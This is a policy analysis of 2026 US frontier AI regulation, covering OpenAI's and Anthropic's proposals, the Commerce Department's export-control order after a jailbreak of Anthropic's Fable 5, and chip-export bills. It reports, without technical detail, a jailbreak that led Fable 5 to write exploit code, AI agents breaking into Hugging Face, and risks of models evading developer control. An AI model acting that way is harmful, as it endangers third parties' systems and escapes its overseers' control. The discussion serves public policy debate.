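OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt the duties these laws share, such as publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents, and to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Under the proposal, CAISI would become a permanent institution. Once it had enough expertise and staff, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release.

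CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block it. The developer would decide whether to release it, then publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, for example because it was short of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wanted CAISI-certified assessors to periodically examine developers above certain capability thresholds. They would look first at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, and at powerful models used only inside a company.

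Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, get access to the developer's most capable models, and publish a review, including any disagreement about how dangerous the models are.

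Anthropic wrote that there should ultimately be a way to block or deter the release of very dangerous models, and gave policymakers several options. An agency might fine a developer, forbid further releases until the developer fixed a violation or, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse of these powers, the agency might have to win in court first, or rely on the developer's or the evaluator's assessment of the risk instead of its own. Anthropic said governments could begin with a lighter version.

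*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's essay published alongside the framework, was less tentative. He compared frontier models to aeroplanes and wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block or reverse the release of models that failed high safety standards.

| | OpenAI, 2 June | Anthropic, 10 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The most capable models, with no compute figure | Developers above 10^25 operations that pass a revenue or spending test |
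| Outside testing | CAISI before release, plus certified assessors | Independent evaluators, and perhaps eventually a government agency |
| If a model looks dangerous | The developer decides and publishes its response | The government could block or deter release, under one of several designs |
| State frontier laws | Override them once the federal framework is in place | Keep them unless the federal law is at least as strong as this plan |
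| Chip exports | Strengthen controls and close loopholes | Not in the framework; the essay asks for tighter controls |

Amodei said he had not asked for this sooner because he thought nobody knew enough about the risks in 2023 and 2024 to write good rules. He had seen in Anthropic's own safety policy that requirements that turn out to matter little can take up nearly all the compliance work. By 2026 he considered the danger clear. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the proposals, says that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

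This account fits Anthropic's March 2025 filing, which called for mandatory tests only if evidence of serious risk emerged. Fifteen months later, the company said such evidence had emerged.

### Compute triggers and capability triggers

The cluster that trained Llama 3.1 would reach Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 18 days, and at $2 per chip-hour the run would cost about $14 million. Many companies can afford that, so Anthropic's financial tests would mostly determine which developers are covered. They would cover a developer that had no revenue but spent over $1 billion a year on research, which the revenue test in SB 53 does not. A start-up like Recursive Superintelligence, which had raised $650 million, would still be exempt from the main duties under both Anthropic's proposal and SB 53.

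Anthropic's lower compute threshold would also stay useful for longer than the states' 10^26. At the rates of progress that Epoch AI and Amodei estimated, developers will be able to match a 10^26 model with 10^25 operations after 20 to 27 months. Anthropic's threshold would therefore cover models of that capability for roughly two years after they began to fall below the states' threshold. Anthropic accepted that such models would then fall below its own threshold too, and suggested that lawmakers might add a threshold based on capabilities.

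OpenAI's trigger is better in principle because it depends on what a model can do. But it comes too late for duties that have to start before training, as supporters of compute thresholds had pointed out in the debate over SB 1047. Also, unless CAISI examined every plausible candidate, the developer would run the tests that decided whether CAISI had to examine the model. Results can depend on the computing time and tools the tester gives the model, so a developer that wanted a lower score could probably get one.

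The two approaches may be more similar than they look. OpenAI wanted to build on the state laws, so Congress could keep those laws' compute threshold for the general duties and use a capability test to select the models CAISI would have to evaluate. OpenAI's plan would allow this, although it does not mention a compute figure.

Neither company's June proposal would have required developers to get permission before a training run. Both companies wanted outside experts to pay attention to models used internally, but a developer could still have trained and used such a model without permission. Their rules on incidents were also narrow. OpenAI wanted companies to report critical incidents involving deployed models, and Anthropic copied California's definition. Neither rule would clearly have applied to the Hugging Face break-in that July.

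### How much OpenAI's evaluation would bind

*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a clause-by-clause critique by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, examines what OpenAI's plan would need to work. CAISI could not block a model, and developers could release theirs after the deadline, so the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to finish on time.

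If five developers each released a qualifying model every two months, CAISI would have 30 evaluations to do a year. If each evaluation took one team six weeks, a team could finish eight or nine a year, so CAISI would need four teams to keep up. With two teams, about 13 of the 30 models could legally be released without a completed evaluation.

OpenAI wanted a deadline because, without one, an underfunded agency could delay every American release indefinitely, and a hostile administration could deliberately do the same to one company. But Congress could address that risk without allowing every release whose review runs past the deadline. For example, it could let CAISI extend the deadline when early results are alarming.

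The Institute for Security and Technology also objected that the plan depends on measurements nobody yet knows how to make. There is no agreed test for recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and OpenAI expected CAISI to develop the methods partly in cooperation with the companies it would be measuring. The plan also does not define "severe risk", although several of the duties depend on that term. The institute warned that such gaps can last for years, citing the law on reporting cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

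Anthropic's plan has some of the same weaknesses. It too relies on evaluators who mostly do not exist yet, and it would require developers to hire one within six months of enactment. Its definitions are more precise because several come from California. The Institute also suggested that, with only about five frontier developers, a government team might be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Anthropic described a government evaluator as the ideal, but as a later step.

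### State laws and chip exports

OpenAI wanted Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks once the comprehensive federal framework was in place. States would keep their powers over subjects such as child protection and electricity. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that Congress can override a state law in a day, but CAISI would need years to build the tests that were supposed to replace it. OpenAI's phrase "in place" could mean that the tests have to be working first, or only that Congress has passed the law. The second reading could leave several years with no effective rules.

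Anthropic set stricter conditions for preemption. It proposed that Congress leave state laws alone unless the federal law was at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own plan. Even then, the federal law would override state laws only on the specific functions it had taken over, and obeying it would not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. OpenAI also ruled out blanket protection from liability, two months after supporting the Illinois bill that offered something close to it.

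OpenAI asked for stronger export controls on chips and called leadership in advanced compute "a frontier safety strategy". It argued that strategic compute capacity would let the United States evaluate and govern frontier systems when national security required it. That is a good argument for having plenty of chips at home, but a weaker one for limiting China's supply, unless one adds Amodei's argument that a larger lead would give American companies time to be careful.

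Anthropic's framework does not mention chip exports, but Amodei's essay discusses them at some length. He credited export controls with a major part of America's lead and wanted to expand and tighten them and coordinate them with allies. He called two pending chip-control bills, MATCH and AI OVERWATCH, a good first step. He proposed that democracies share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny both to adversaries. The Decoder's headline, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, refers to this part of the essay.

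Anthropic asked the government on the same day both to deny compute to China and to regulate Anthropic according to how much compute it used. By June, OpenAI was also asking for domestic obligations alongside export controls, although the obligations were lighter than those Anthropic proposed and OpenAI had not said that compute should trigger them.

### From the employees' letter to the November essay

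On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools could control how fast developers made their models more capable, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had proposed doing in June.

In OpenAI's 9 September post, which also endorsed four California bills, Lehane called for mandatory national regulation based on capabilities and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He wanted governments to set common standards for when development should slow or stop. He also wanted companies to tell victims promptly when a model broke into another organisation's systems during development or testing, a requirement missing from OpenAI's June plan. The post did not mention chip exports.

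A few days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing this whatever its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments while keeping the export controls.

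The second step added a way to make American companies wait for one another, which Amodei's 2025 safety argument for chip controls had lacked. A company bound by a limit on pace also has a stronger commercial reason to want chip controls, because a Chinese competitor with enough chips could use the delay to catch up.

Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, both responded favourably to the September call. Axios later reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also backed it.

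Anthropic's private lobbying was less ambitious. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

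Anthropic said the bill represented its June framework, but the bill was weaker in at least two ways. The framework's options included blocking a model that posed "significant" risk, even if the danger was not imminent. The framework also discussed public or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent, whereas the bill let a developer pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

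Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. The two bills differ partly in scope. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power and the blocking power in Anthropic's draft both require imminent danger, but the Act's power also covers the development of a model, while the draft's covered only release and use. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as a company long seen as the safety-minded laboratory and now on the defensive. Anthropic soon promised to revise the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

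On 30 November, Amodei (2026) made a much stronger proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and government power over the pace of frontier AI development. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposal is closer to the licence Altman requested in 2023 than anything Anthropic had previously proposed. Amodei still rejected a general pause, which he thought would be impossible to achieve and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

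Amodei also changed his emphasis on state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting a federal bill to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. That would leave states more room than the narrow preemption of June, and much more than the October draft. Between that draft and this statement, advocates who might have been Anthropic's allies had attacked the draft, and Democrats, whose lead sponsor favoured a federal floor, had won both houses of Congress. He may have changed his mind about the risk, the politics or both.

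The reception was cooler this time. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, called it chilly outside Anthropic, though Mowshowitz strongly agreed with the positions on state law and liability. A chief executive can support the idea of slowing down without risking much, but may be more careful about a law that sets how long the company has to wait.

### Open-weight models

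Developers also disagreed in July over open-weight models. OpenAI signed an open letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, and Anthropic did not. In September, Lehane said OpenAI believed that America needed both open and closed models, and that most open models were well behind the frontier and competed on cost and control. He warned against letting frontier safety rules become "open-weights policy by another name".

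Anthropic's framework suggests a possible reason it stayed out. The framework's developer obligations make no separate provision for open weights, and some would be hard for an open developer to meet. Covered companies would have to protect their weights from theft, which would serve little purpose once anyone can download them. The government might also order a company to restrict a model already in use, which raises the problem Meta had with SB 1047's shutdown duty. Under a law based on the framework, a developer above the thresholds could still release a large open-weight model, but would take a considerable risk in doing so.

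OpenAI's plan is more lenient on open weights, perhaps too lenient. Testing before release matters most for open models, because the developer cannot withdraw them afterwards. Under the plan, a developer could publish a model's weights even if CAISI warned that the model was dangerous or ran out of time to do so.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Some critics on the left had a similar worry in September. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump was a fool to say no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow down, had just had two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. Scientific American reported that sceptics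 saw some of Anthropic's warnings as a business strategy that drew regulators' attention to the frontier while the company kept racing towards it.

A mandatory waiting period could protect the leading company. If every developer has to wait 90 days at the same stage, a company that reaches that stage two months before its rivals also finishes the wait two months before them. The wait would cost the leader money, since it would have to sell its old model for longer, but its competitors would lose the chance to overtake it by moving faster.

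The charge applies less well to the June threshold. A start-up would have to earn $500 million or spend $1 billion a year before the duties applied, so the companies with the most reason to object would be OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which can afford compliance staff. Anthropic also asked for penalties that rise with global revenue, which would cost the largest companies much more than California's fixed maximum.

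Hashim made almost the opposite complaint to Sacks's, that Anthropic's business interests had made its October bill too weak. Regulation can serve the companies it covers by requiring very little of them or by keeping competitors out. The leaked draft is better evidence of capture through weak requirements than the November essay is of capture through exclusion.

Lehane answered worries about entrenched incumbents by arguing that frontier laboratories already write most of their own rules, so public standards and independent checks would reduce their power. This argument is persuasive only if someone other than the laboratories writes the standards. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when people accused it of regulatory capture. This shows that the company was persistent, but it does not answer the accusation.

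Anthropic's voluntary steps are a better answer to the charge that it wants only to burden its rivals, because a company with that aim would have waited for a rule that bound them too. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, which no law requires, and Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that it had also delayed training. Still, Amodei says that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit, so these steps also have some commercial value.

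### How much opposition to domestic duties remains

By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that had argued most openly for chip controls, were both asking for federal rules that would bind them. There is less evidence about the other companies.

| Company | Position on duties at home | Domestic half of the asymmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Duties above 10^25 operations, and government power to block risky training | Absent |
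| OpenAI | Mandatory federal tests and audits, triggered by capability; supports the state laws until Congress acts | Mostly gone |
| Google | Objected to thresholds in law in 2025; Hassabis backed slowing down in 2026 | Unclear, probably weaker |
| xAI | Musk supported SB 1047 and responded well to the September plan | No clear opposition to compute-based duties |
| Meta, Microsoft and Amazon | Supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws | Present in 2025 |

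Hassabis and Musk endorsed a general plan, which does not commit Google or xAI to any particular bill. For Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, their positions on the 2025 moratorium are still the clearest evidence of their views, though these may be out of date. Microsoft's position has changed before: it proposed licences for the largest models two years before it supported the moratorium.

OpenAI still preferred a capability trigger to a compute threshold, and in June it wanted the federal law to replace state laws. Its main remaining reservation was about who could stop a model. In September, Lehane wanted governments to set standards for slowing or stopping development, but he did not ask for an agency that could order OpenAI to stop. He expected OpenAI to support imperfect bills if they materially raised safety standards.

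## Export controls applied to Anthropic's own models in 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. Two days earlier, Amodei had proposed that the government be able to block dangerous models. No federal statute governed the release of AI models inside the United States, and the department used export law, which it also uses to keep advanced chips from China. It lifted the controls on 30 June.

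### What the order stopped

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for helping selected organisations find and fix flaws in their software.

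A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). Anthropic faced civil and criminal penalties if it gave access without one. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

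The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic shut both off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A company that already verified its customers' nationality might have been able to keep serving Americans.

On 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He left the controls on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list of approved users at any time (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls four days later. Fable 5, which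 had been on sale for three days before it became unavailable, returned on 1 July after about two and a half weeks.

### The jailbreak and the fix

The order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

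Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the full hacking abilities of the underlying model. Anthropic disagreed, saying that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in playing the jailbreak down, but it named the models it had tested, so others with the report could check its claims. Security researcher Katie Moussouris, who read the report at Anthropic's request, also thought the danger was overblown, according to coverage quoted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026). Lutnick's letter gave no technical details.

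The two sides also disagreed about what should happen after a jailbreak. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases. David Sacks, who had recently left as the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon and was therefore responsible for any hole in Fable's safeguards, however small. He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials had asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes, without giving details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be partly true if Anthropic was willing to fix the model but not to withdraw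 it.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model writes. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

The classifier was probably not the only reason the controls ended. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The executive order on AI that Trump had signed that month left such cooperation voluntary.

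Semafor reported another concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A list of approved Mythos users would have helped with that, but a better classifier on Fable would not.

### How export law reaches a model

BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and in private by sending it an "is informed" letter instead of publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but never for anything as broad as the Anthropic directive.

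Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground does not readily explain restricting civilian users in countries such as Canada.

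If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents do not count as foreign, but many researchers on work visas do. A control aimed at other countries can therefore stop a researcher in San Francisco from working on her employer's model.

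It is less clear what exactly Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities:

| What counts as the export | Who would need a licence to get it | How well it fits the rules |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who handle them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Well |
| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who obtain them | Arguably |
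| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Doubtful |

The order depended on the third. A control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users, since the weights never leave the servers. A control on dangerous outputs would have justified cutting off every foreigner only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block those outputs, which was the point in dispute.

BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. If Lutnick's reading is right, BIS may already have much of the power the bill would give it, perhaps including power over Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad.

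The department's best argument may rest on distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If distillation can copy a model's abilities, access to the model starts to look like a transfer of the technology. Anthropic has helped to make this case by saying that Chinese laboratories have kept close to American ones partly through "large-scale distillation attacks".

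Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws a comparison to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports even though an expert can laboriously reverse-engineer it. The comparison is a good argument against treating access as an export for foreigners inside the United States. For users abroad, the BIS opinions on remote software are a stronger argument.

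Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The controls ended a week later, so a court may never rule on that claim.

The Trump administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which included controls on model weights, as too burdensome. It then imposed a stricter control on two models by letter.

### OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6

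OpenAI also held back a model that month, at the government's request rather than under an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices wanted the company to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. Altman had discussed the model with Lutnick the day before. According to Axios' source, Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

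OpenAI agreed, but said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including those who defend computer systems. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began.

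A White House official denied that the government had cleared the model. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes the official as saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official also pointed out that Trump's executive order ruled out mandatory licensing.

That may have been formally true for OpenAI, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's voluntary process, according to S&P Global. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, called the result essentially a licensing regime that the government officially denied having. That was literally true for Anthropic for 18 days,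 while OpenAI faced something closer to a request backed by a threat.

Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that officials were also worried about hacking abilities in general, but that concern doesn't explain why Anthropic got a letter threatening penalties when OpenAI got a request. OpenAI had shown officials its model before launch, but Anthropic said it too had worked with the government, spending weeks testing Fable's safeguards.

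### Whether the developers changed their views

Anthropic continued to support regulation. On the night of the order, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When the controls ended, it asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. It also kept supporting chip controls. The proposals in Amodei's essay on slowing AI development, published in September, three months after the order, would have left them in place.

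Anthropic's complaint about process is in some tension with its support for restricting Nvidia's H20 chip. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia, without a public rulemaking, that it needed a licence for the H20, and Nvidia could have made much the same complaint. Anthropic could answer that the H20 order kept a product from China, whereas the June letter kept one from all of America's allies. That is a good defence of the chip policy, but it doesn't make private orders to single companies any more transparent.

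OpenAI's position also changed little. The process it went through in late June resembled the CAISI evaluations in its 2 June plan, but without a deadline. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, Altman called it "a very productive process" and said there were things to improve next time.

Both companies published their plans before the order, so the order cannot have caused the plans. It may have made the companies more eager for a statute, since even without one, they could no longer release models freely.

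Amazon, Microsoft and Google began working with Anthropic on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Kahn noted that OpenAI was not in the initial group. Anthropic's draft scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. Helping to write the scale does not commit Amazon, Microsoft or Google to a position on export controls or mandatory testing.

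### Whether the order worked

Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass defended the order by pointing to its speed. Officials had acted within days of the launch, and two weeks later they were satisfied enough to let more than 100 institutions use Mythos 5 again. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless presents the legal case for the order, which is that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of civilian product with military uses that they exist to govern. Congress had failed for years to pass a law that could have served the same purpose.

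But the order was badly matched to the danger. An American criminal with a jailbroken model can attack a hospital as easily as a foreign one can, and Lutnick's letter did not bar Americans from using Fable. The order protected against American criminals only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. It also shut out British security teams and the foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped with the fix. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, found it absurd that the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China.

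Kahn wrote that the order also gave potential customers abroad, especially in Europe, reason to doubt whether they could rely on American models. Kahn added that more companies were considering open-weight models, the most capable of which were Chinese.

Critics blamed the lack of a statute. Just Security argued that without broader safety rules, the department might have no option except private, one-off orders. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export authority the "least answerable instrument" the administration had. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, because "is informed" letters do not require the sign-offs that licence applications do. A source told Axios that an agreed scale for jailbreaks might have avoided the export controls.

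A statute might have changed the outcome as well as making the process fairer. Biden's reporting rules would not have let the government stop a release, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency power requires an imminent catastrophic risk. A jailbreak that only reproduced what Haiku 4.5 could do would hardly qualify, so Fable 5 would probably have stayed on sale. Officials who thought the jailbreak was much worse than that would have had to show why.

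## The 2026 chip bills: Anthropic leaves a trade group and OpenAI goes quiet

Congress spent much of 2026 deciding whether to write chip export controls into law instead of leaving them to the Commerce Department. Anthropic supported three bills that lawmakers wanted to attach to the defence policy bill, the NDAA, and in September it quit a trade group that opposed them. OpenAI had asked for strict controls on China in March 2025, but by October 2026 it had reportedly stopped pressing for them. In November, during a scandal at Nvidia, OpenAI reportedly backed them again.

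### What the four bills would do

The AI OVERWATCH Act would treat exports of advanced AI chips much like arms sales, which the government must report to Congress in advance. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) reported that the committee's version would also have banned sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least two years. Negotiators later cut the ban to 18 months.

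The Commerce Department already kept Blackwells from China, so the ban would mainly change who decides whether to allow sales. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, saw the bill as part of a struggle between Congress and the president over export policy. Negotiators shortened the ban from two years to 18 months, which matters in that struggle because it could give President Trump time to approve sales. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, a two-year ban would last until about three weeks before he leaves office. An 18-month ban would end in mid-2028, when his administration would have more than six months left. Blackwell would be an older chip by then, as the H200 was when Trump approved its sale.

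For other advanced chips, Congress would get 30 days to block a licence. That power is limited because Congress would have to pass a law, which the president could veto. The more practical effect might be that members of Congress would know who was buying the chips before they shipped. American Compass adds that the sales could not benefit an adversary's military or reduce American supply, which the GAIN AI Act was also meant to prevent.

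To curb smuggling, the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. The same House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March. One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replied that quickly to a server in Singapore could not be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away.

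The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. American controls on these machines work poorly unless allies adopt similar ones, because the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron make some of the most important tools. According to Faisal, the bill would restrict sales and servicing of their equipment and give partner governments 150 days to align their controls. The servicing limits would affect machines already in Chinese factories. Negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted tools with a requirement for American permission, so ASML could keep some of this business. The company expected about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

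The MATCH Act also weakens Jensen Huang's argument that chip controls help Huawei, because Huawei gains less from a protected market if its suppliers cannot get the machines they need to make more chips.

The fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House in January but was not one of the three in the defence package. It would extend export controls to chips that people use over the internet. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that a Chinese company can build a data centre in the United States and legally use it from abroad.

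Part of this bill could become law even if the bill itself does not pass, because the negotiated AI OVERWATCH Act includes language on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The administration had also been working on its own rule, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*.

| Bill | Main requirement | Businesses most affected |
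|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | An 18-month ban on Blackwell-class sales to China, and congressional review of other licences | Nvidia and AMD |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring of exported chips | Chip vendors and their foreign customers |
| MATCH Act | Limits on selling and servicing chipmaking tools, matched by allies | ASML and Tokyo Electron |
| Remote Access Security Act | Export controls on using chips over the internet | Cloud providers |

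None of the four bills would put a duty on a developer because of the size of its training runs, so OpenAI and Anthropic could support all of them with little direct burden on themselves.

### Smuggled chips

The smuggling cases that prosecutors had brought by early 2026 involved thousands of chips, but Nanos and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, think the true total is far larger. They estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, that is 1.2 million H100s, or about as much computing power as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

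In January 2025, Amodei thought a country could hide $1 billion in chip purchases but would struggle to hide even $10 billion. At $30,000 each, 1.2 million chips would cost $36 billion. If SemiAnalysis is right, far more chips got past the controls than he expected.

The public evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of the mismatch arises because Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The server category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

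Price is better evidence, because the servers that China received through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical of a server full of AI chips and far too much for an ordinary one. Nanos and colleagues estimate that public statistics show at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 per server and eight chips in each, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips, less than a fifth of their total estimate. The rest of the estimate depends on other years, other routes and data that the firm sells to subscribers. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest route is through the United States, where buyers re-export the chips.

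Even the 220,000 figure would be a strong argument for the Chip Security Act. But tracking would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia, because those chips would be where their owner said they were.

### Copied models

Supporters of chip controls also pointed to distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. In June, FDD Action (2026), a national security advocacy group, published a coalition letter that listed "distillation attacks" among the ways China was eroding the American lead, along with smuggling, remote cloud access and Chinese chip production. FDD Action urged Congress to put the AI OVERWATCH Act and limits on remote access into the NDAA.

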